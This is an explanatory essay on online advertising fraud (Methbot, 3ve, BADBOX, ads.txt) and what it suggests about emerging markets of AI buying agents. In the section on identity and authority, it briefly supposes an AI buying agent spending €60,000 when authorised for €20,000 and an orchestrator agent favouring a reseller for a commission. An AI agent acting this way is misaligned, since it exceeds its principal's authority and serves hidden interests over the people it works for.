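# Lessons from online advertising fraud for markets of AI agents

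## How automated ad sales work and where AI agents now do the trading

Online advertising fraud means charging advertisers for ads that no person saw, or that ran somewhere other than where the seller claimed. Programmatic advertising, in which software buys and sells ad space, often by auction while a page loads, creates many opportunities for this fraud. *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019) cites one estimate that programmatic sales would make up 83% of US digital display advertising by 2020, and another that ad fraud losses were $8.2 billion a year in 2015.

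More recently, AI agents have entered the same market. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can take actions such as negotiating or paying. Some agents now plan and book advertising campaigns, while others shop or hire other agents. Like the older advertising software, they deal with machines owned by strangers, often through middlemen. The advertising industry has had more than a decade to learn how people exploit this arrangement.

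### From page load to payment

Suppose a woman in Leeds opens a match report on her local newspaper's website. The newspaper is the publisher, the term for the owner of a website, app or channel that sells advertising space. That space is its inventory, and each display of an advertisement is an impression. A shoe company would pay to reach this reader, but it has no dealings with the newspaper and does not know that she has just opened the page.

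*Appendix M* (2020), part of the UK Competition and Markets Authority's study of digital advertising, describes the usual sequence. When a reader opens a newspaper's web page, her visit triggers a request to several exchanges, the companies that auction impressions (single showings of an advertisement). The trade used to separate exchanges from supply-side platforms, which sell on behalf of publishers, but the two have largely merged. Each exchange sends a bid request describing the page, the seller and the visitor to demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. Each demand-side platform compares the request with its customers' campaigns, estimates what the impression is worth to each, and replies with a bid. The exchange ranks the bids by price and by any priorities the newspaper has set. The newspaper's ad server, the program that manages its advertising space, then compares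 the winning bids with deals the newspaper has made directly with advertisers, and picks one advertisement. The auction has to finish within 100 milliseconds, according to *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide.

The path is often longer. The winner of an auction may be another exchange, which then holds its own auction, and Bashir and colleagues point out that repeated resale can put many transactions between the true source of an impression and the platform that finally supplies the advertisement. A reseller is an intermediary that sells other companies' inventory through an exchange account it controls, whether it got the space from the publisher or from another intermediary. The Leeds impression might go from the newspaper to a reseller that bundles local news sites, then to a second reseller, then to an exchange, and finally to the shoe company's buying platform. It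 might also arrive there by several routes at once. The CMA found that buying platforms had no efficient way to recognise such duplicates, so a platform could end up bidding different amounts for the same space.

The *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) defines the common message format for these auctions. It comes from IAB Tech Lab, the nonprofit that writes technical standards for the advertising industry. The winning bidder gets a win notice, which reports the win to its pricing software, and a separate billing notice when payment is due. Each exchange decides when to bill. One may charge when the advertisement reaches the device, another only when it was visible on the screen.

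Each company between the advertiser and the publisher takes a cut. In the CMA's evidence, buying platforms kept roughly 5% to 20% of the advertiser's spending, and exchanges kept 5% to 35% of what they sold. If the shoe company spends £10 on a thousand impressions and the money passes through one of each, the newspaper receives about £9.03 at the lowest rates and £5.20 at the highest. Any agency fee or reseller's margin would be in addition to these cuts.

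Most of these fees are percentages, so an intermediary earns as much from a fake impression as from a real one at the same price, unless someone discovers the fake and asks for a refund. The fee itself therefore gives intermediaries no reason to look hard for fakes, though many do filter the impressions they handle and could lose customers if they didn't.

The last payment goes to whoever holds the seller ID, the account number that an exchange gives to each party it pays. Exchanges have sometimes paid publishers and carried the risk that a buyer would default. The newspaper group DMG Media told the CMA that this was becoming rarer because exchanges were seeking "sequential liability" clauses, which pass the loss down the chain towards the publisher when a buying platform does not pay.

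### What each party can see

A bid request is a set of statements by the seller's side. Version 2.5 of OpenRTB requires little more than an ID number for the request and a description of one impression. The site's domain and page address are optional, a missing field means "unknown", and a publisher may ask the exchange to replace the site's name with an alias. One intermediary told the CMA that a buyer in an open auction gets "only declaratory information" from the exchange and cannot check whether it is accurate or authentic.

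| Party | Can observe for itself | Has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Visits to its own pages and the bids that reach it | That the visitor is a person; what the advertiser originally paid |
| Reseller | Its supplier and its customer | Everything beyond those two |
| Exchange | The account it pays, the requests it receives, the bids | The visitor, and also the page if the request came through a reseller |
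| Buying platform | The bid request, its customers' campaigns, the notices after a win | The page, the visitor and the seller's right to sell |
| Advertiser | Its bill, its suppliers' reports, sales on its own website | That the reports describe real showings to real people |

The table makes the situation look slightly worse than it is, because the parties can buy or build checks. Some exchanges told the CMA that they use automated methods to block bots and that they audit the domains behind bid requests. The advertiser's own ad server records the domains and pages where its advertisements load, and specialist measurement companies sell further tests. All of these checks infer what happened from technical traces, which a fraudster can manipulate.

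### Invented visitors, spoofed domains and hidden resellers

The oldest fraud is faking the audience. A fraudster sets up a plausible website, signs it up with ad exchanges and sends it fake visitors. For example, the owner of a recipe site rents servers that open its pages a million times a night, and advertisers pay for the ads displayed. The industry's broader term is invalid traffic, which covers all visits or clicks that should not be counted or charged for, whether or not anyone meant to cheat.

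Domain spoofing means selling an impression under the name of a website where it does not appear. For example, a bid request offers space on *The New York Times*, the shoe company bids on that basis, and its advertisement runs on an obscure gambling blog. Bashir and colleagues note that the fraudster may also fabricate the impression entirely, including the page and the reader.

Hidden resellers are harder to define, since reselling is legal and common. The deception lies in concealing whose inventory is for sale and who has resold it. *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) gives the example of a fake sports-news site that an exchange would never accept. The site sells its ad space through a respectable sports publisher's account and gives the publisher a share of the revenue. This practice is called dark pooling. Unrelated websites share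 one seller ID, which hides where an ad will appear. Sharing an ID is ordinary when one company owns all the sites, so a buyer learns very little from seeing two domains behind one account.

This fraud needs an accomplice, or at least a careless middleman, because the exchange pays the account that the seller ID belongs to. If the fake site merely copied the respectable publisher's ID into its requests, the exchange would pay the respectable publisher. To get paid, the fake site needs an arrangement with the account's owner. Vekaria and colleagues add that the owner may be an intermediary that pools many small sites and vets them badly, so two publishers can end up sharing an ID without either having planned it.

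### Where AI agents come in

Two competing technical efforts aim to let AI agents trade advertising. Scope3, Yahoo, PubMatic and three other companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025, and IAB Tech Lab named its own set of standards, AAMP, in February 2026. Both draw on general-purpose protocols from AI companies. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a model call outside software, and Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents exchange messages.

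MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join* reported that at AdCP's launch, a buyer's agent asked an agent of the advertising company Swivel what inventory it had, and enlarged the order during the exchange. A person approved the purchase. The software described in IAB Tech Lab's *Ad Buyer Agent* starts from a campaign brief. One agent splits the budget between channels such as television and mobile, specialist agents search sellers' catalogues, and the system ranks the results and books the deals. Human approval before it commits the money is optional.

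Rijo wrote in August 2026 that in nearly every deployment of AI agents in advertising so far, the agent either only makes recommendations or waits for approval before it acts. The social network X, for instance, lets agents create campaigns, but each one starts paused.

The design already includes intermediaries. Prebid's *AdCP Ecosystem Integration*, documentation for open-source software that sells publishers' space, describes an "orchestrator" that finds several sellers' agents, queries them and coordinates purchases across publishers. It finds them by reading agent cards, files in which each seller's agent states its identity, its tools and how to log in. For example, a hotel chain might give its buying agent €20,000 to reach people planning a trip to Portugal. The buying agent passes the job to an orchestrator, which queries five sellers' agents. One belongs to a travel magazine, and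 another to a company that resells space on forty websites and describes them as "premium travel". No one sees the whole purchase, because the hotel chain sees only the orchestrator's summary and each of the forty websites sees at most an order from the reseller.

The same structure appears outside advertising. Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect millions of specialised agents to handle a significant part of the economy, and in their scheme an agent that lacks the means to finish a task must delegate it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a bank's agent that relies on another company's model, a data provider, a wallet operator or a further agent, each with its own suppliers. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) discusses open markets where agents act as customers, providers and brokers, and may not share an identity provider.

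Little of the current infrastructure records such chains, a problem similar to one that ad-buying platforms faced in 2016. According to *AIP* (2026), when one agent delegates to another over MCP or A2A, nothing verifies the first agent's authority, limits what the second may do or logs the handover. *AI Identity* (2026) contends that no protocol can prove which person authorised which action by the third or fourth link, though this may change, since *AIP* proposes a chained token for that purpose. *AI Identity* also cites a survey by the software vendor Gravitee in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into how their agents communicate with one another. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a vendor.

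### Identity, authority and honest conduct

Three questions help distinguish these cases. The first is who the party is, and checking this is called authentication. The second is whether the party is allowed to do what it is doing, and checking this is called authorisation. An agent gets its permission through delegation, in which its principal, the person or company it acts for, passes on limited authority. The third question is whether the party is behaving honestly, and because no credential can establish that, somebody has to look at what it does.

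In the Leeds newspaper example, the buying platform confirms that the seller really is the newspaper. It also checks ads.txt, the public file in which publishers list their authorised sellers, and confirms that the exchange may sell the space. But the newspaper, short of readers in August, has bought 200,000 visits from a traffic broker, and they are all bots. Both checks pass, and the shoe company still pays for advertisements that no person sees. Conversely, a reseller without permission may show a real advertisement to a real reader.

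People in the business easily confuse these questions. The CMA's appendix states that invitation-only auctions "eliminate any potential risk of domain spoofing or fraud". Inviting a known newspaper deals with spoofing, but it does nothing about bots that visit the newspaper's site.

The same gaps exist with agents. The hotel chain's buying agent may prove whose agent it is and still order €60,000 of advertising when it was authorised to spend only €20,000. The orchestrator may have every permission it needs and still rank the reseller first because the reseller pays it a commission. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formally draws part of this distinction, defining ownership as what ties an agent to the human responsible for it and delegation as what grants it a particular permission for a fixed period. The owner can revoke the permission early if the agent misbehaves, but only if somebody has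 noticed the misbehaviour. Agent registries, which link an agent to the organisation answerable for it, help mainly with identity. The payment schemes for shopping agents listed in *Provable Authority* (2026), from Google, Visa, and OpenAI with Stripe, deal with identity, authority and checkout.

### The parallel is a hypothesis

We don't know whether agent markets will repeat the problems of online advertising, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. Agents might reduce the number of intermediaries between advertisers and publishers. Under AdCP, the advertiser's agent sends the advertiser's requirements directly to publishers' agents, and one executive quoted in AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand* expects direct communication to "remove some unnecessary intermediary layers". Speed may also matter less, because a campaign booking does not have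 to finish in a tenth of a second. That leaves time for a person to read and approve it, although a company that runs thousands of bookings a day will be tempted to switch off the approval step.

Probably the biggest difference is that an advertiser never sees the impressions it pays for, while a shopper whose agent buys a kettle finds out within days whether it arrives. All three frauds depend on the advertiser not seeing what it bought. So the parallel should be closest where agents buy things their principals cannot inspect, such as data, leads or other agents' work, and pay by the unit through several intermediaries. If such markets have little fraud even without much checking, the advertising record is a poor guide to them.

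## The Methbot and 3ve frauds

Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve") were advertising frauds that faked both the readers and the web pages. Most advertising fraud is known only from a detection company's report, but these two led to criminal cases that made emails, accounts and sworn testimony public. Much of what follows comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), which charged eight men. An indictment contains only allegations, but a jury later convicted Aleksandr Zhukov, who led Methbot, and two of the three 3ve defendants pleaded guilty.

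### Methbot's servers posed as readers

Methbot ran from September 2014 to December 2016. Zhukov's group rented servers in commercial data centres in Dallas and elsewhere, and programmed each one to act as both the website and its visitor. Each server opened a mostly blank page with a space for an advertisement, reported that the page belonged to a well-known publisher, and put the space up for auction. The winning bidder's advertisement then loaded on the blank page, where no one saw it. Zhukov looked for sites to imitate by searching the web for "top 10000 domains".

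Making a server look like a person took more work. The programmers wrote a browser that scrolled, moved a simulated mouse, clicked a random number of times and appeared to be logged in to social networks. A to-do list from June 2015 included Facebook logins for about 40% of the fake readers. One member warned that videos had to play for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views. Zhukov also studied the fraud filters that American security companies sold. In December 2016 he offered a prospective partner "100% USA traffic" that could get past them.

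The servers' IP addresses, the numbers that identify their internet connections, could also have exposed the fraud. An exchange can look up an address in a registry to see who holds it and whether it serves a home or a data centre. Few people browse the web from data centres, so the group leased hundreds of thousands of addresses and filed false registry entries that made them look like home connections from American internet providers. In May 2016 one member told a leasing company to relabel about 261,000 addresses, spread them over more cities, and reduce the number in small cities to match their populations.

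Published figures for Methbot's size differ. The indictment gives more than 1,900 servers, 650,000 addresses and 5,000 spoofed domains. After the trial, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York raised these to more than 2,000 servers, 765,000 addresses and 6,000 publishers in *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud* (2021). The later figures are better, but both sets are minimums, so they don't contradict each other. White Ops, the New York detection company that exposed Methbot, had counted 571,904 addresses, according to eWeek's *Russian Methbot Attack Defrauds Advertisers* (2016).

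### 3ve used other people's computers

Sergey Ovsyannikov, from Kazakhstan, had helped Methbot's programmers disguise their browsers and had bought fake traffic from them for his own companies. In December 2015 he and two partners started a separate scheme that ran on computers in real homes and offices. They gained access to a botnet, a network of computers infected with malicious software and controlled remotely. At one point they could use more than 1.7 million machines, about a million of them in the United States.

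An infected computer contacted one of the gang's "redirect" servers, which sent it to a second server that stored fake web pages. The computer loaded one of these pages in a browser hidden from its owner and downloaded a video player. The redirect server then supplied an ad tag, a piece of code that requests an advertisement. The computer used the tag to offer the page's ad space to an exchange, and reported its own IP address and the page's false address. The winning advertisement then played in the hidden browser.

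On 17 May 2018, for example, a computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an advertisement for a nonprofit hospital in West Islip, also on Long Island. The hospital would have considered this a good result, because the advertisement seemed to have reached a local reader on a real computer.

The gang did not need to forge registry entries, because its addresses actually belonged to households and businesses. Security companies could still flag a machine for suspicious behaviour, so over about four months the gang's software checked more than 9.7 million IP addresses to see which ones those companies had already linked to advertising fraud. Ovsyannikov told colleagues not to send flagged machines to exchanges that relied on the companies that had flagged them. Those machines could presumably still earn money at exchanges that used a different security company.

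### Both gangs had contracts and sent invoices

Engadget's *Large-scale ad fraud ring is stealing millions of dollars a day* (2016) asked how the Methbot gang got paid, since advertising companies would presumably need its bank and contact details. They had these details because Zhukov ran a company, Media Methane, that presented itself as an advertising network, an intermediary that places other companies' advertisements on publishers' sites. Media Methane had arrangements to place advertisements for other networks. Buying platforms paid the exchanges, the exchanges paid the networks, and the networks paid Zhukov.

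Ovsyannikov's group did the same with a company registered in Edinburgh. The group also held accounts on legitimate exchanges, according to AdExchanger's *Why The DOJ Finally Cracked Down On Ad Fraud* (2018). A customer that looked into these companies would have found real businesses with real bank accounts, but the companies misrepresented the publishers and the readers. When the two schemes began, buyers did not have ads.txt files to check a seller against.

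Some of the gangs' customers had little reason to look closely at the traffic. In December 2016 an employee of another advertising network sent Ovsyannikov a list of "high filling" publishers' domains, those whose ad space sold well, and asked him to increase his traffic. The next day Ovsyannikov's colleague Yevgeniy Timchenko added ten of them to a list titled "New companies for spoofing". The network later paid the gang more than $340,000 for that month. The prosecutors don't say whether the employee knew the traffic was fake. In the Methbot case, *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit referred to one paying customer, Verta Media, as a co-conspirator.

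### Estimates of the losses differ enormously

Prosecutors put the losses at more than $7 million for Methbot and more than $29 million for 3ve. But White Ops (2016) had announced that Methbot was stealing "as much as $3-5 million per day". At that rate, the gang would have taken the $7 million that prosecutors counted over more than two years in about two days.

White Ops calculated its figure by multiplying the number of video advertisements Methbot could serve in a day by the average price advertisers paid, about $13 per thousand (Krebs on Security, 2016). The gang tracked its business in an online control panel, and the indictment gives the panel's figures for one day in October 2016, which provide a check on White Ops's estimate.

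| | White Ops's estimate | The gang's records for one day |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 200 to 300 million | Just over 16 million |
| Price per thousand | About $13 | About $3.50 |
| Daily total | $3 million to $5 million | About $56,000 |

White Ops's total is between 50 and 90 times larger. Most of the gap comes from volume. On the recorded day, Methbot's servers sent 442 million bid requests but sold only 16 million impressions, fewer than 4% of those offered. White Ops may have counted something closer to offers than to sales. Even when Zhukov was trying to attract a business partner that December, he claimed only 20 to 50 million impressions a day.

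The rest of the gap comes from price. White Ops used an average of what advertisers paid, while the control panel recorded what the gang received after intermediaries had taken their cuts. Those cuts probably explain only part of the difference. At the fee rates the CMA found, an advertiser would pay between about $3.90 and $6.70 for the seller to receive $3.50, if the money passed through one exchange and one buying platform. Additional resellers would raise the advertiser's price.

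The prosecutors' figure is probably too low. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the trial judge set the loss at $7.6 million, based on Google's calculation of payments for advertisements sent to Methbot's addresses. That calculation may well have missed purchases that did not go through Google's systems. The judge also needed only a reasonable estimate, and $7.6 million was well above the $3.5 million required for the sentencing increase that Zhukov was challenging.

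Still, the true loss was probably far below White Ops's estimate. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Zhukov kept 75% of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, which implies that the whole gang took in about $6.4 million. At $3 million a day, ten weeks of fraud would have cost advertisers $210 million. That would be possible only if intermediaries kept about 97% of the money or investigators missed most of the gang's income.

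In the press release *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted* (2018), the U.S. Attorney's Office describes the $29 million for 3ve as what businesses paid for advertisements that no one saw. According to the indictment, however, the gang received that amount between January 2016 and May 2017. Intermediaries had taken their fees before the money reached the gang, and the scheme ran until October 2018, so advertisers lost more than $29 million, perhaps a lot more.

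White Ops was much better at detecting the fraud than at estimating how much it earned. An FBI computer scientist testified that almost all the IP addresses on Zhukov's drive matched the company's published list. The report containing the dollar estimate never went into evidence. White Ops sold fraud detection, so a high estimate helped its sales, but it could have made the error in good faith, because multiplying a fraudster's capacity by the average market price gives a figure far above what the fraudster earned.

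AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* (2016) stretched the estimate further by converting the daily figure into more than $1 billion a year, which it compared with an industry-wide fraud estimate of $7.2 billion. The same article reported that Methbot had started to increase its volume significantly only in October 2016, which is a good reason not to multiply the daily figure by 365. Industry totals, such as the $8.2 billion estimate for 2015, are also hard to use unless their makers state whether they counted advertisements offered or advertisements paid for, and at whose price.

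### What the arrests achieved

White Ops stopped Methbot by publishing its IP addresses on 20 December 2016, so that advertising companies could block them. Zhukov's group began deleting its records, including more than 26,000 emails from one account. One of its programmers searched the web for his own name alongside "methbot", and told an associate that "[t]he companies that get fooled consider it fraud". Ovsyannikov carried on with 3ve for almost two more years despite the exposure.

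A public blocklist would have worked poorly against 3ve, which used IP addresses that belonged to real people. Shutting 3ve down abruptly would also have warned its operators, so the FBI prepared a joint operation with White Ops, Google and other companies. Malaysian police arrested Ovsyannikov on 22 October 2018. The FBI then took control of 31 internet domains and redirected their traffic so that infected computers could no longer reach their controllers. Eight of the domains belonged to a separate fraud that the FBI had found during the investigation. The FBI also obtained information from 89 servers. In November, Bulgaria arrested Zhukov and Estonia arrested Timchenko.

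A jury in Brooklyn convicted Zhukov in May 2021. That November the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million. He lost his appeal in April 2023. Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty and were also sentenced. In 2022 Switzerland transferred $15.1 million of 3ve's proceeds to the US government, according to *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). That is about half of the revenue named in the indictment, a good result given that the fraud had moved its money through shell companies.

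But authorities arrested only three of the eight defendants, all in countries willing to extradite them. The other five were at large when the case became public, and one, Aleksandr Isaev of 3ve, was still at large in 2022.

People in the industry disagreed about whether the case would deter anyone. Per Bjorke of Google, who had worked on the takedown, said in 2018 that fraudsters would think twice. In AdExchanger's *Conviction Of Russian Ad Fraudster Sets Precedent* (2021), Shailin Dhar, who ran a measurement company, called $7 million a drop in the bucket. He expected a hundred other traffic networks to replace Methbot and wanted prosecutors to pursue larger sellers of fake traffic inside the United States. Later botnets fit Dhar's prediction better, although nobody can say how much fraud there would have been without the arrests.

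### From hacked computers to infected TV boxes

The largest recent cases run on cheap household electronics. BADBOX 2.0 hijacked 10 million TVs and sent five billion fake advertising requests a week, according to *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026). Google sued its alleged operators in July 2025, but the defendants were 25 unnamed people or entities in China (The Hacker News, 2026). Google was in a much weaker position than the prosecutors in 2018, who had names and could wait for suspects to travel.

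In November 2026 HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption* described a successor, BADBOX 3.0, as the largest advertising fraud ever disclosed. At its peak, the operation generated about 40 billion fake bid requests a day, according to *BADBOX 3.0 Returns as the Biggest Ad Fraud Operation Ever Disclosed* (Faisal, 2026). Infected TV boxes played video advertisements in invisible windows and spoofed real streaming apps in their bid requests, much as Methbot had spoofed newspapers' domains. *A new malware network is generating 40 billion fake ad requests* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that some boxes arrived already infected.

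Forty billion requests is about 90 times what Methbot sent on its recorded day. If each request earned what Methbot's did, the operators would have made about $5 million a day. But that calculation would repeat the mistake of 2016, when HUMAN was called White Ops. The count doesn't show how many requests led to a payment, and exchanges may have rejected nearly all of them.

Botnets of infected computers were committing advertising fraud before Methbot ran it from data centres, but the way criminals get the devices has changed. The computers that 3ve used were infected after people had bought them. Google blames the manufacturer for XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes that Google and its partners dismantled in November 2026. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports Google's conclusion that Videostrong, a Chinese company, built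 a hidden way to install software into the boxes and sold access to criminals. Rijo (2026), in *Google bans Videostrong over backdoor it built into 1.3 million TV boxes*, reports that advertising fraudsters were among those who paid for access.

Google requires makers of Android devices to pass security tests. Videostrong got around them by waiting to load the malicious software until just after the owner first switched the box on, when the tests were already over. Google says it has since fixed this weakness.

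Residential proxy services also rent out the internet connections of the infected boxes' owners, so that a customer's traffic appears to come from someone's home. Zhukov had to forge registry entries to make servers in Dallas look like households. Today a fraudster could keep the servers and rent real home IP addresses for them.

In mid-2026, the FBI and Google disrupted NetNut, a proxy network of at least two million devices. Google warned that proxy operators who lose devices start buying capacity from their competitors and reselling it. A proxy company can therefore lose much of its botnet and still have home connections to sell, so Google says it must now target several connected suppliers at once.

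## Listing authorised sellers with ads.txt and signing ad requests with ads.cert

Ads.txt and ads.cert are standards meant to stop domain spoofing, the sale of ad space under a false website name. An ads.txt file is a public list of the accounts that may sell a publisher's space. Ads.cert adds cryptographic signatures, which let a buyer check who sent an ad request and whether anyone altered it on the way. IAB Tech Lab introduced ads.txt in May 2017, and within two years most of the popular websites that auction their space had a file. Ads.cert has spread slowly, although it lets buyers verify more than ads.txt does.

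### What 16 publishers found in 2017

A publisher can count the impressions it sells, but it can't see what other sellers offer in its name. To find out, a group of 16 publishers, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mail*, worked in 2017 with Google, Amobee and Quantcast, which all run buying platforms. The platforms supplied data on the requests they had received for 26 of the publishers' domains, and the publishers compared it with reports from their own ad servers. Digiday's *Study* and Shields's *Google study warns of widespread video ad fraud, encourages wider ads.txt takeup* (2017) reported the results.

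| For the average publisher | Display ads | Video ads |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges it used | 12 | 2 |
| Exchanges that offered its space | 22 | 26 |
| Accounts it used | 28 | 6 |
| Accounts that offered its space | 129 | More than 1,000 |

Across all 26 domains, requests overstated the supply of video space by a factor of 57 and of display space by a factor of four. In the worst cases, only one in 400 video impressions and one in 23 display impressions were genuine. *The New York Times* sold no video on the open exchange and authorised no resellers, but it was still writing to companies at least once a week to tell them to stop offering its space.

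The study's best-known figure, that advertisers spent $3.5 million a day on fake video space, is much weaker than its others. According to Shields, the platforms saw about 700 million false video requests a day, and the study assumed a price of $5 per thousand. Those numbers multiply to exactly $3.5 million, so the estimate counts every false request as a sale. White Ops's estimate for Methbot probably had the same problem. Methbot's recorded sales were under 4% of the impressions it offered. At that rate, 700 million requests would have earned about $130,000 a day. Other fraudsters may have sold a different share, but the true loss was very likely well below $3.5 million a day.

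The account counts do not depend on any assumed price, and they show the problem that ads.txt addresses. A buyer that received a request from one of those thousand accounts had no public list of the six real ones to check it against.

### What a line of ads.txt contains

A publisher puts the file at a fixed address, its site's name followed by "/ads.txt", where anyone can read it. Bashir and colleagues reproduce this line from CNN's file of May 2019:

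`google.com, pub-7439281311086140, DIRECT, f08c47fec0942fa0`

The first field names the exchange that may sell CNN's space. The second is the seller ID, the number of the account that the exchange pays. The third is DIRECT if the publisher controls the account, or RESELLER if the publisher has authorised another company to control it. The optional fourth field is an ID for the exchange, issued by the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that certifies companies against fraud. A publisher that wants nobody to auction its space can post a file that lists no sellers, as YouTube did.

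Suppose the Leeds newspaper's ads.txt file has two lines. One authorises the newspaper's own account, number 4410, at an exchange called Northbid. The other authorises a reseller that bundles local news sites, using account 7725 at an exchange called Southbid. The shoe company's buying platform downloads the file, then receives three requests that all name the newspaper's website.

1. A request arrives through Southbid from account 9003, which belongs to a gambling blog. The newspaper's file doesn't list that account, so the platform rejects the request.
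2. A request arrives through Northbid from account 4410, because a woman in Leeds has opened a match report. The account matches, and the platform bids.
3. Another request arrives from account 4410, but the visitor is one of the 200,000 bots that the newspaper bought from a traffic broker. The account matches again. The platform bids, and the shoe company pays for an ad that no person sees.

The blog could copy 7725 into its request, but Southbid would then pay the reseller instead, which makes the list hard to cheat. The check needs no cooperation from the blog or the exchange, because the buyer only has to compare a number with a file.

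If ads.txt had existed in 2015, it would probably have blocked much of Methbot's business, because few of the publishers that Zhukov imitated would have listed the accounts through which his company's partners sold ad space. But it would not have stopped a fraudster who set up his own website, listed himself as its seller and sent his bots there.

### Google made the list matter to publishers

A list of authorised sellers only helps if buyers reject everyone else, and buying platforms would lose some of their fees by filtering. Mani Gandham, who ran a content marketing company, pointed out in Digiday's *'It's not the silver bullet'* that a platform could "integrate" ads.txt in less than a week by downloading the files, and then never use them to reject anyone. Advertisers mostly trusted what the platforms told them. Google's buying platform, The Trade Desk, AppNexus and MediaMath had said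 they would filter, but it wasn't clear how many others would.

Google had the most influence because it ran both a buying platform and one of the largest exchanges. It began adding ads.txt filters to its products in 2017. It then announced that by December 2018, buying platforms in its exchange would purchase only authorised impressions unless they opted out. Bashir and colleagues describe this as a strong incentive for publishers to post a file before the deadline. Until then, the main benefit of posting one was protection from impostors, which most publishers could not measure. Afterwards, a publisher without a file risked losing bids from any platform that kept the default setting.

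Google's default can't explain all of the adoption, because almost half of the popular sites that auctioned ads already had an ads.txt file in April 2018, eight months before the deadline. Some may have added one because of Google's earlier filters, and others probably wanted to stop the kind of spoofing found in the 2017 test.

### Adoption and compliance from 2018 to 2019

The best evidence on ads.txt comes from Bashir and colleagues, who downloaded the files 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019. They started with Alexa's 100,000 most popular websites and added newly popular ones, for a total of 240,000. After each round, they also visited the sites with an automated browser to see which companies were involved in showing the ads.

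Among the original 100,000 sites, the share with an ads.txt file rose from 12.7% to 19.7%. Many websites show no ads or don't sell them by auction, so they have little use for a file. Among sites that auctioned ads, the share rose from 46.6% in April 2018 to 62.3% a year later. Popular sites were more likely to have a file, and 87% of the sites in the top thousand that auctioned ads had one.

To measure compliance, the researchers reconstructed 135 million chains of web requests that ended in an auctioned ad. For each sale, they checked whether the publisher's ads.txt file named the exchange that made it. The share of publishers with only authorised sellers in their chains rose from 46% in April 2018 to 77% in April 2019. Unauthorised sales tended to happen about one step further down the chain than authorised ones, where less reputable companies were involved.

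Even so, eight of the 20 exchanges and sellers that publishers most often authorised were found buying unauthorised space. Many of the companies involved had publicly called for strict enforcement. The researchers couldn't tell why they bought it. Large exchanges also continued to sell space that nobody could check. On Google's exchange, 41% of the publishers that the study observed had no ads.txt file.

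These compliance figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers compared only the names of exchanges, not account numbers. If CNN's file listed Google, a sale through Google counted as authorised, whichever account made it. Yet the 2017 test had found spoofers using hundreds of unlisted accounts, some perhaps on exchanges the publisher did use.

The researchers acknowledge that they also could not measure how much fraud ads.txt had prevented, because their browser visited real websites, whereas a spoofed impression appears somewhere other than the named site or doesn't exist. They suggest measuring the effect by becoming a publisher and running experiments, or by getting internal data from a large exchange. They tried to become a publisher, but every exchange they contacted required a site with millions of monthly visitors. The companies behind the 2017 test discussed repeating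 it to see whether ads.txt had reduced unauthorised selling, but had set no date.

Two weaker pieces of evidence suggest that the list did some good. The measurement company Pixalate claimed that ads.txt had reduced ad fraud by 10%, though Pixalate sells fraud detection, and it would be hard to compare sites with and without the files fairly. I find the behaviour of intermediaries more persuasive, at least as circumstantial evidence.

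Soon after ads.txt launched, companies began emailing publishers they had never dealt with, asking to be listed in the publishers' files. Digiday noted that these companies would have had no reason to ask if ads.txt had no effect.

### Misspellings and long lists of resellers

People write most ads.txt files by hand, and they make mistakes. Bashir and colleagues found 2,381 different exchange domains in the files, 1,346 of which did not exist. One publisher typed "rubicnproject.com" for "rubiconproject.com". Others listed doubleclick.net, where Google holds its auctions, when the standard calls for google.com. The advertising group GroupM found at least 45 different labels for two sellers, AppNexus and Google's exchange. These errors mostly hurt honest companies, since a buyer that can't match a misspelled name may reject a legitimate seller.

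The file also has to stay online. Google's *Ensure ads.txt/app-ads.txt can be crawled* explains that Google tries to read each file every 24 hours. Google deletes the entries it has stored if the server replies that the file does not exist, but keeps them for up to five days if the server has a fault.

Long lists are a more serious weakness. The median file grew from 25 valid lines to 40 in a year, and a third of publishers had at least 100. The news site ArcaMax had 3,617, of which 3,183 were for resellers. Each listed account can offer ad space in ArcaMax's name and pass the check. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the publisher vets the companies it lists, and that vetting is unlikely to be careful for more than three thousand accounts.

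Some seller accounts also cover many websites. The largest group of identical ads.txt files belonged to 233 sites that sold through AdThrive, which appeared to use its own seller IDs for all of them. This is a legitimate service for small publishers, but it resembles dark pooling, and a buyer can't tell the two apart from the file alone.

An ads.txt line also doesn't specify what kind of ad the account may sell. An exchange authorised to sell a newspaper's banner space can therefore relabel it as video, which costs more, and still match the file.

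### Apps and televisions

An app has no web address where a file can be posted, so in March 2019 IAB Tech Lab introduced app-ads.txt. The buyer takes the app's ID from the bid request, looks it up in the app store, finds the developer's website in the listing and reads the file there. If the ID is wrong or the listing has no website, the buyer never reaches the file.

This happens often on connected televisions (CTV), which are TVs and plug-in devices that stream over the internet. The table combines figures from Pixalate's *CTV Ad Supply Chain Trends Reports* for Q4 2025 and Q1 2026 with Pixalate's estimates of invalid traffic reported in EMARKETER's *Roku tops CTV SOV as ad fraud soars*.

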